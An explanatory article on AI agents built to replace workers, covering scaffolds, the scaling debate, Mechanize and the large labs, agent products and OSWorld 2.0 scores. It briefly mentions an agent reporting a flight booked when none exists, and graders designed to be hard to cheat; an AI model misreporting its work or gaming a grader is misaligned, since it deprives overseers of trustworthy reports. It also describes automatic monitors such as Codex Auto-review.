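# AI agents built to replace human workers, and the claim that the technology only needs scaling

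## What is a job-replacing AI agent, and what does "it only needs scaling" mean?

A job-replacing AI agent is a computer program built to take over an employee's job, whereas a chatbot or coding assistant helps a person do theirs. It combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets the model read files, operate other programs, send messages and keep working without a person prompting each step.

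Several companies are building AI agents to replace human workers. Many of their leaders and investors believe the technology already exists and only needs scaling, meaning more computing power, data and training. Critics reply that something basic is missing. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "scaling" has more than one meaning and partly because doing the tasks in a job is not the same as doing the job.

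### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. The network is made of layers of simple numerical units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or "weights". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples. Most leading models share one design, or architecture, called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism identifies the most relevant parts of the input, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

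On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls, as the AI company Hugging Face explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). If the answer depends on a figure in a spreadsheet, the model can only output a request for the file, and something else has to open it.

That something is the scaffold. Suppose an accounts department wants an agent to check an invoice. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the invoice and a list of tools with a description of each. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, say to look up a purchase order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The next output might be a request for the delivery note, or a draft email to the supplier. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the work is done or the scaffold reaches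 a limit the engineers set, such as a maximum number of steps. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported.

The loop separates an agent from older kinds of office automation. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps and calls a model at some of them, from agents, in which the model's own outputs determine the next step. Agents suit work in which nobody can predict the number of steps, but they cost more, and errors can compound because each step builds on the ones before.

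Hugging Face separates the scaffold (the instructions, tool descriptions and remembered text) from the harness (the code that runs the loop), but notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, and the broad sense is good enough for comparing agents with workers. It also notes that testing an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, so a score may improve even if the model hasn't. The agent's closing message may also differ from the outcome, for example when it says it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

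### Where the computing power goes

Developers first pretrain the model on a vast and varied collection of text and other data, from which it learns to predict what comes next. No one has to mark its predictions, because the data already contains the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Agents often train in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks with a grader attached.

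Developers can also use more computing power while the model is running. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps take more computation. This lets the model work longer on a problem without changing its weights.

People call all three "scaling". For years, most progress came from larger models and larger pretraining runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from later training and from computing power applied when the model is used. Someone who says "scaling works" in 2026 may therefore mean something quite different from someone who said it in 2020.

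### A job is more than its tasks

A task has an input and a result that someone can check. A job contains tasks, but the person who holds it also finds out what needs doing, coordinates with other people, gets better over time and answers for the result. An accounts clerk is a good example because so much of the work looks easy to hand over. The US occupational database O*NET rates the importance of each part of the work in its entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The ratings below are O*NET's, and the right-hand column is an interpretation.

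| Part of the job | Importance (out of 100) | Can a manager hand it over as a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking figures, postings and documents | 92 | Yes. The records go in and a list of errors comes out |
| Reconciling bank transactions | 85 | Yes |
| Coding documents by company procedure | 83 | Yes, if someone has written the procedure down |
| Matching order forms with invoices | 78 | Yes |
| Keeping up working relationships | 74 | No. There is no finished product |
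| Organising, planning and prioritising work | 68 | Partly. Someone must know what the department needs this week |
| Making decisions and solving problems | 62 | Routine cases only |
| Resolving conflicts and negotiating | 50 | Rarely. The other side has to accept who is speaking |

When an invoice comes in £400 above the purchase order, spotting the difference is one task. The clerk also has to work out whom to ask, and learns that the warehouse manager agreed to a larger delivery over the telephone. The next month, the clerk remembers what happened with this supplier and rings before the invoice arrives. When the auditor asks why the company paid, the clerk explains. No one assigned most of this work, and some of it left no record that software could read.

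The clerks' own answers to O*NET's questions are consistent with this. Two-thirds have face-to-face discussions every day, 60% make daily decisions that affect other people, money or the employer's reputation, and 81% say being exact is extremely important. But 32% say that a mistake they could not easily correct would not be serious at all, so clerical accounting is probably one of the safer occupations in which to try an agent.

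*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either assist with one task or do it alone while a person does the other. If the tasks are easy to split, AI takes one and the job narrows. If they are hard to split, AI makes the worker better but does not replace them. A summary of Garicano's work from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance says tasks are hard to split when people need to coordinate, when knowledge from one task helps with another, or when an employer can only measure the combined results. It gives the example of radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

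The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which the payoff from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. An agent that matches invoices but passes every discrepancy back to a clerk saves less than its share of the tasks would suggest. The model also implies that savings can arrive suddenly, once quality crosses a threshold and AI can run a long stretch of the sequence unaided. Counting the tasks AI can do can therefore overstate or understate the share of jobs at risk. These are still theories, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that direct evidence of AI regrouping tasks within real projects is limited.

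Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a firm believer in scaling, draws a similar distinction for programmers. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called AI writing 90% of the lines of code a very weak criterion. The stronger criteria, in order, are that AI writes all of the lines, does 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, does all of today's tasks, and finally reduces demand for engineers by 90%.

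An agent that could do a whole job is called a "drop-in remote worker". The phrase comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI and founding an AI investment firm (Axios, 2024). Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, describes an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues and completes projects that would take a person weeks. Aschenbrenner predicts that employers will adopt such an agent far more easily than weaker systems because they will not have to reorganise the work around it.

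### Three positions on scaling

The strict version of the scaling claim is that more computing power and data will produce reliable agents without any change to today's methods. The broad version is that today's architecture will suffice, given more scale and ordinary improvements in training, scaffolds and memory.

Even *Situational Awareness*, which advises readers to trust the trendlines, relies on the broad reading. Aschenbrenner divides progress into three parts. Computing power for training was growing about threefold a year, and more efficient algorithms were adding roughly as much again. The third part is "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps. Models in 2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and could not work on a problem for days. Aschenbrenner expected the first two parts together to produce about a 100,000-fold increase over four years, but he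 expected unhobbling to turn a chatbot into a coworker. He comes close to rejecting the strict reading when he discusses data, arguing that developers would run out of internet text for pretraining and that progress would level off without something new.

Amodei's version sounds stricter, though it allows for new training goals, such as the one RL adds on top of pretraining. In his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever new techniques matter little and that only a few ingredients count: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and some technical conditions that keep the numbers stable. Amodei told Patel that pretraining and RL, together with a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it, "may just be enough". A million tokens (word fragments) of such text would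 take a person days or weeks to read, and Amodei considers making room for more an engineering problem.

Patel was not persuaded. A video editor who has worked for Patel for six months has learned what Patel and the audience like, and Patel knows of no way to teach a model on the job like that. Programming may be an exception, because much of what a newcomer has to learn is in the code itself.

The third position is that job-replacing agents need a new architecture or a new way of learning. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, objects in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that once a language model is in use, "the weights never change". Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, argue that the world is far too large for any training set or simulation to cover, so a capable agent has to keep learning from its own experience. Advocates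 of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", on the advantage of methods that grow with computing power. Sutton replies that the essay called for algorithms that scale with computation and never said algorithms were unimportant. In Sutton's view, language models scale this way only until they run out of human text to learn from. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, points instead to how poorly models apply what they have learned to new situations, saying in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". None of these people is neutral, since Amodei sells the current technology and Sutton, Javed and Sutskever have all founded companies to pursue something else.

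A much-quoted survey shows how easily the positions are confused. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked 475 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, and 76% thought one route to it unlikely or very unlikely to succeed. Fortune (2025) described that route as "scaling up current approaches". TechSpot described it as adding computing power and data to current models, and Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, as scaling up large language models. A researcher who expects transformers to reach AGI with better training and memory could think the route unlikely to succeed under all three descriptions and still hold the broad reading. The question was also about AGI, which is harder to achieve than an agent that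 can do an accounts clerk's job.

The positions do make different predictions, and some evidence would tell them apart.

| Position | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading | With the training recipe and scaffold held fixed, more computing power and data let agents finish longer work with fewer failures | Gains level off at a fixed recipe, or appear only when developers change the training or the scaffold |
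| Broad reading | Transformer-based agents hold whole jobs for months with no redesign of the work, including jobs that no one trained them for | Every new job needs its own practice tasks, or agents are no better after six months in a post than in the first week |
| New architecture or way of learning | A system of a new kind does the same job better for the same computing power, or ordinary agents stall at the same point for years | Agents with fixed weights learn a post as well as a person does, using only notes and long inputs |

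Scores that rise from one year to the next do little to settle whether scaling is enough, because developers usually change the model's size, training and scaffold together. Disproving the strict reading of the claim doesn't disprove the broad one, though critics sometimes argue as if it did.

Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job, is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic is working on it, and Amodei thinks a solution within a year or two is likely. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying one in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. If longer memory and better notes solve the problem, the broad reading of "it only needs scaling" stands. If the solution requires models whose weights change as they work, Sutton will have been right about what was missing, even if Anthropic is right that it was not so hard to add.

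"Ordinary improvements" is also a vague phrase, and without a deadline people could keep defending the broad reading however often progress disappointed them. Its advocates have given dates, though, and Aschenbrenner's is the end of 2027. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when an AI with six months on the job would be as good as a human editor with the same experience. Amodei said one to three years, which he called a hunch and put at about 50/50.

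## Which companies are trying to replace workers, and what do they say they want?

Most companies that build AI agents avoid saying they want to replace people, but Mechanize, a start-up in San Francisco, says so openly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI are pursuing aims that would put many jobs at risk, though they tend to talk about empowering people and sharing the benefits. Smaller start-ups target particular departments, and some advertise their agents as substitutes for staff. Part of the attraction is that employers spend far more on wages than on software.

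### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had all worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that studies trends in AI. In April 2025 they announced a company that would "enable the full automation of the economy". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) measured the market by the total pay of all workers, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Their backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of the programming site GitHub, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas also invested, so both have a stake in automating work, though they disagree about how soon models will learn on the job.

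Mechanize builds simulated workplaces (RL environments) and sells them to AI labs, which use them to train agents. Its revenue comes from the training budgets of a few labs, although it cites a $60 trillion market. It says it is focusing on software engineering for now, but its long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy". It started with software because code is easy to grade. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), one engineer spends about a week building each task, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair and hard to cheat.

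Mechanize's founders thought job-replacing agents were still far off. Their announcement described the models of the time as unreliable, weak at handling long inputs and unable to carry out long-term plans "without going off the rails". Barnett expected it to take 10 to 20 years to train agents for any job done at a computer, and Besiroglu and Erdil expected 20 to 30, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. They still believed that enough practice in realistic environments would produce such agents, so they accepted the broad reading of the scaling claim, but on a much slower schedule than Aschenbrenner's.

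In *You Better Mechanize*, the AI commentator Zvi wrote that starting the company made sense given the founders' beliefs, but that those beliefs were wrong. He thinks AGI is nearer than they do. He also objects that they expect its problems to be remarkably easy, and no harder if companies speed up development.

Other critics asked why the founders would not build tools to help workers instead. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) called this a "false choice". The founders argued that technologies build on one another, so each tends to appear once its prerequisites exist, whoever is working on it. Two inventors independently found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders concluded that societies can delay a technology but cannot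 give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

The founders considered some apparent counterexamples. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, but coal and gas could replace it, and countries went on stockpiling nuclear weapons, which nothing could replace. Human cloning seemed to be an exception, though they thought it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They expected agents that replace workers to be irresistible because a tool still needs someone to use it. A person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

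The cleaning example explains well why employers would want autonomous agents, provided that the agents can work unsupervised. The history is weaker support for founding Mechanize, because it concerns whether someone will eventually invent a technology, while much of the dispute is about when, and about what comes first. A ten-year delay would matter a good deal to someone ten years from retirement. In *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the founders' essay, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago rejected their determinism and argued that people can steer which technologies develop sooner. Barnett and colleagues also left the timing open, since they described the only real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it.

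The launch made many people angry. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others suspected that Epoch's research had been helping to develop the most advanced models. Besiroglu responded to the worry about jobs by saying that wages could rise, because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". He added that even if wages fell, people would still have other income, such as rents, dividends and government welfare.

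The argument about complementary roles only works for partial automation, because AI could perform every paid role if Mechanize achieved its goal. The argument about other income depends on who owns the assets and what governments choose to pay. The founders supported ideas such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but The Decoder found no concrete plan for the transition. Barnett argued on ethical grounds that the benefits of a richer society would outweigh the harm from lost jobs.

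In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's 35 or so employees and license its technology. Earlier in the year the start-up had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. The Next Web pointed out that the $1.5 billion could cover salaries and licence fees as well as payments to investors, so it was not a purchase price. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reported that Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind by September. Mechanize kept its other business and has a new chief executive. Google probably wanted to improve its coding agents, a narrower aim than the founders' mission. Those agents had a reputation for being worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed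 $1.5B deal* (2026), and Mechanize knew how to find out where coding models fail.

### The large AI labs

OpenAI's mission is to make sure that everyone gains from AGI, which its 2018 charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Even if such systems existed, employers might keep human workers, for instance because customers preferred dealing with people or the law required it. But a company that wants to build systems that outperform people at most paid work can't treat job losses as an unlikely side effect.

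OpenAI's more recent language is gentler. *Our principles* says AI can "empower everyone to achieve their goals" and promises that the company will resist the concentration of power. A June 2026 policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) repeats those principles and also includes "universal prosperity". *OpenAI redefines its mission*, from the German technology site heise, contrasts this emphasis on economic benefits with the charter's focus on safety and long-term risks. A company could automate most work and still want everyone to share the proceeds. OpenAI can pursue automation through its products, but sharing the proceeds depends largely on governments.

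OpenAI has set more specific targets for automating its own research. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI, defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a demanding standard for tasks, but a human intern is also expected to learn how the laboratory works and need less direction by the end of the summer. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision. For now, OpenAI's employees set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

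Anthropic has used the phrase "virtual collaborator", which suggests a colleague more than a replacement. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested several times that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs*. By mid-2026 Amodei was saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs and change what employees do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse". Newport took both remarks as a retreat from talk of automation.

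Amodei's newer position, about parts of jobs, may be less of a retreat than it sounds, because it is true whether or not workers are let go. If an agent takes over half the work of ten accounts clerks, the employer can keep all ten and have them do more, or keep five. Which happens depends on how much more work there is to do.

Anthropic's own workforce gives some idea of how AI agents can affect jobs. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, and the company sold more per salesperson and processed more contracts. Over the same period, junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise.

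This fits Amodei's warning about entry-level work but is limited evidence for it. The share of junior positions can shrink without their number falling, and other changes in the company could have contributed. Anthropic also makes the agents and has reorganised its work around them more thoroughly than most employers could.

In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $150 million to a fellowship that will pay 1,000 people early in their careers to spend a year helping non-profits use AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) acknowledges that the benefits of AI "could come at the cost of significant disruption" and accepts that AI companies should invest in "the workers absorbing the change". A company would have little reason to make that commitment if it expected only to assist people.

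In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, Newport reported. That October he joined a $16 million investment in Plato, a San Francisco start-up that builds simulated jobs for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). The investment is consistent with his forecast, but it suggests he expects agents to need a lot of practice as well as bigger models.

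Google DeepMind's leaders have also described AGI as near. When Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026, he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and spoke of a new age of discovery, according to SmarterX's *Hassabis and Dean Headline Google AI Leadership Changes*. That forecast isn't a plan to replace employees, and hiring Mechanize's engineers to improve coding models doesn't commit Google to automating every job.

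The companies' dates are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "research intern" for well-defined tasks, under human direction | September 2026 (OpenAI says it has reached this) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Human-level performance on most or all professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher, under human supervision | March 2028 |
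| Mechanize's founders, in 2025 | Agents able to do any job done at a computer | Roughly 2035 to 2055 |

Mechanize's founders predicted the latest date partly because they set the hardest test, since holding every kind of office job is harder than performing professional tasks well. Commercial interests may also have influenced the forecasts. A lab that sells agents benefits if customers expect the agents to be ready soon, while a supplier of training environments benefits if labs believe that much training remains.

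### Advertising replacement and advertising help

*This AI company wants to take your job* (The Star, 2025) recalls that for years technology executives usually said, "We're not automating workers, we're augmenting them". Its reporter thought most of them were lying. Mechanize was striking because its founders were open about wanting to replace workers.

Some start-ups go further and advertise their products as replacements for workers. Artisan ran a campaign with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Dyos groups it with Mercor and CoverzAI as start-ups that promise to do away with human labour, but notes that these companies aim to automate certain departments or tasks. Artisan's slogan therefore covers far more work than its business does. It's a poor guide to what an agent can do, though managers can see from it that the savings would come from hiring fewer people.

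A company's promise that its product will assist workers isn't a reliable guide to whether they will keep their jobs either. An agent that can't do a whole job may still reduce the number of people an employer needs. Suppose a tool lets nine people do the work of ten. The supplier can truthfully tell employees that it helps them, and tell investors that customers might pay up to a tenth of their payroll for it. The employer decides whether to cut the tenth job, and might do so by not filling a vacancy when someone leaves.

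It is therefore more useful to sort companies by whether they expect a person to direct and check the work, and by whether their price depends on a person no longer doing it, than by whether they "assist or replace" workers.

### Why suppliers compare their prices with salaries

The basic reason to sell an agent that replaces a worker, rather than a tool that helps one, is that the supplier can charge much more for it. In an invented example, an accounts clerk earns £30,000 a year and uses a software tool that costs £40 a month, or £480 a year. The supplier could add features and perhaps double the price. If it sold an agent that did the clerk's whole job, it could charge £15,000 a year, about 31 times what it earns from the tool now, and the employer would still save half the salary.

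Mechanize applied the same reasoning to the whole world's wages, which it put at about $60 trillion a year. Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who now runs a company focused on "upgrading humans", estimated that knowledge workers alone receive about $50 trillion a year. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero*, he argued that companies had never wanted to pay it. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If both were right, knowledge workers would receive five-sixths of all the pay in the world, leaving a sixth for all other workers, including those in farming, construction, cooking, driving and care.

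Mechanize's $60 trillion figure is also far larger than the market for agents that work at a computer, because it includes manual jobs that would need robots. Besiroglu said the company's immediate focus was white-collar work.

A bigger problem is that an agent's supplier may earn much less than the wages the agent replaces. Ben Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, told Lichtenberg that AI workers are so much cheaper than people that slightly worse work wouldn't matter. Employers could also add any number of them almost instantly. That gives employers a strong reason to buy agents, but competition could limit what suppliers charge. If the clerk's replacement costs £2,000 a year to run and several companies offer something equally good, the price might fall to £3,000. Most of the old salary would then go to the employer or its customers. The supplier could keep charging £15,000 only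 if rivals couldn't match its agent or if switching was difficult.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, agreed that businesses would ideally need no workers, but objected that people without wages can't buy what the businesses make. This is a serious problem for an economy that automates everything, but it does little to deter a single employer, whose own employees are a tiny fraction of its customers. Besiroglu's reply about rents, dividends and welfare also answers Imas's objection, if enough people receive them.

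The price also has to be low enough that the employer still saves money after paying for supervision. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The company's employees have therefore begun building tools to monitor the agents. If a manager on £50,000 spends a fifth of the week checking the accounts agent, that costs the employer £10,000 and cuts the £15,000 saving to £5,000. If the manager spends a third of the week on it, keeping the clerk would have been cheaper.

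## What is sold as an AI worker, and how does it work?

The products on sale in late 2026 mostly carry out assignments for a person who still has the job, although suppliers may compare their prices with salaries. The customer chooses the assignments, connects the agent to some of the company's software and decides which actions need approval. Products differ in how much they do before anyone looks at the result, and in who pays if it is bad.

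### The products on sale

Coding agents are one of the biggest businesses in AI. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex, and the San Francisco start-up Cognition sells Devin. An engineer describes a bug or a new feature, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs tests and submits a "pull request" (PR), a proposed change that someone can merge into the main copy of the program. Cognition promises on Devin's product page that the agent "won't stop until the PR is ready to merge". Devin can also start its own Windows, Mac or Linux machine, click through what it has built and record a video of the test.

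In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents on projects lasting days or weeks. According to *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026), if an engineer asks for an Android version of an iPhone app, a Bot divides up the work, assigns it and keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone version changes. The Bot joins the team's Slack, a workplace messaging service, as a member. Cognition says the Bot remembers context for weeks and contacts people when it is stuck or needs a decision. The company also says usage grew tenfold in two weeks among dozens of early customers, but usage of a new product starts from almost nothing, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the work.

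Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, argues that the product around a model matters more as models get smarter, because engineers need more ways to direct and inspect the work. Wu sells such a product, but some independent evidence also suggests that the software around a model matters. The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning between calls. This result favours the broad reading of the scaling claim over the strict one.

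Agents for general office work have become more independent over the past year. Anthropic's Claude Cowork reads files the user has shared and operates connected tools, so it can turn a conversation about strategy into the documents needed to carry it out (Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* gives examples). OpenAI's Dots, launched in September, keep working after the user closes the chat. Each Dot works in a browser on a separate cloud computer and can use over 4,000 other apps through OpenAI's plugins, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

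Casey Newton, a technology journalist, tried a Dot on real office work. It turned down a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance broker's document by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget papers, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Newton was impressed. The insurance document is the best example because the information was scattered and nobody had listed where to look. But the trial was short and involved only one person, who was there to read the results.

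In customer service, the software company Salesforce sells agents under the name Agentforce. In June 2026 it announced Help Agent, a ready-made version that it says a business can set up in minutes. By September it had seven ready-made agents for sales, service, commerce and back-office work. Six were on general sale, but Salesforce planned to keep the seventh, an outbound sales agent called Hunter, in a pilot until November, according to Rijo's *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (2026).

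The products that look most like employees are "digital workers", such as Digital Direct Reports, which the Boston company CollectivIQ launched in August 2026. Each agent has a first name, a surname and a role such as recruiter, project manager or executive assistant, along with the permissions and knowledge for that role. It connects to office software such as Outlook, Teams and the project tracker Jira. CollectivIQ's chief executive compared the agents' work to that of "a good junior employee".

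There is little evidence for that comparison. In *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*, Mitchell (2026) names two early users: Buyers Edge Platform, whose leaders also founded CollectivIQ, and Mohegan Gaming, which said it was "exploring" how AI could automate administrative work. Giving an agent a name and a role may help colleagues remember what it is for, but it doesn't make the agent more capable.

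### One assignment, step by step

Filing an expense claim is a good example of what these agents have to do. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes this task as part of a test of agents that operate computers. The user asks only, "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system", and the agent has to find out the rest.

1. **Instructions.** The scaffold sends the model the request and a picture of the screen, where the company's expenses guide is already open. The guide explains which account codes to use and which documents to upload.
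2. **Records.** The receipts and electronic tickets are in the user's email, and the travel charges are in a bank account. The employee's personal details are in an earlier claim, which the request doesn't mention.
3. **Tools and action.** The agent opens each source, works out the correct amount from untidy receipts and enters it in an old-fashioned web form.
4. **A change of plan.** A new email can arrive while the agent is working, and it may alter the claim. The agent then has to go back over entries it has already made.
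5. **Handover.** Some of the evidence is inconsistent. The agent should stop and ask the user, because no record on the computer can settle the matter.
6. **Check and submission.** The agent reviews the form and submits it.

The user has to answer a question at the fifth step but doesn't approve the finished form. In most companies someone in the finance department would still check the claim before paying it.

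Commercial products put the approval in different places.

| Product | What the agent can do alone | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Devin Bots | Plan, write and test code | Before any change for which the customer requires approval |
| OpenAI's Dots | Continue work across connected apps | Before sensitive actions |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Fill routine gaps in the instructions | On consequential decisions, or when a safety check pauses the task |
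| Salesforce's Help Agent | Answer the customer and close the case | When a case needs a human employee |
| Digital Direct Reports | Recurring tasks within the role | "Where needed", in the launch report's words |

Help Agent's output is the most likely to be used without review, since a customer can act on an answer before any employee has seen it. Automatic tests usually check a coding agent's work before it is used, and an engineer often reviews it too.

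Software sometimes gives the first approval. Codex has an "Auto-review" feature that can refuse an action the agent proposes, and other automatic monitors can stop a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, says a user of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action, but a task run through the company's programming interface (API) stops. A business that builds its own agent on the API therefore has to arrange for someone to continue the work.

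### How an agent reads a screen and clicks

Software companies used to build a separate connection for each program an agent needed. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to work through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. This is especially useful for something like an old expenses form, which an agent may have no other way to use.

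The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instructions. The model has to work out what is on the screen, choose the next action and give its position, for example a click 840 pixels from the left and 610 from the top. The scaffold moves the pointer, clicks and takes another screenshot. The model can also scroll, type and rearrange windows. Some scaffolds also send it an "accessibility tree", a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains.

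A model can identify the right button and still miss it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that a small error in position is enough to make a correct plan fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. One of XLANG Lab's tasks, for example, includes a booking page with a moving pop-up.

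Agents often avoid using the screen when they can. XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other software. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on those methods and about 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5 did well when the data had a clear structure, but worse when a rule appeared only in the form shown on screen.

### What a score of 72.6% means

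OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. This score is not the percentage of tasks the agent finished.

OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 long tasks, including visa applications, insurance claims, video editing and data analysis. They use ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, so that every agent starts from the same point. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A grader checks the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. The strict score, which Epoch AI uses in its chart, counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint.

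OpenAI's 72.6% covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and the 40 minutes comes from a simulation of how long the model would take. On the same basis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so the new model scored higher and was much faster. But the 40 minutes isn't fairly comparable with a person's 1.6 hours, because the tasks differ and the human figure is the time taken to finish the work.

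OpenAI's launch table has no strict score for GPT-6 Astra, but other agents' results allow a rough estimate. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 73.1% at one setting and a strict score of 33.3%. An agent from Simular scored 73.0% partial and 28.3% strict, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev. GPT-6 Astra therefore probably completed about a third of its tasks.

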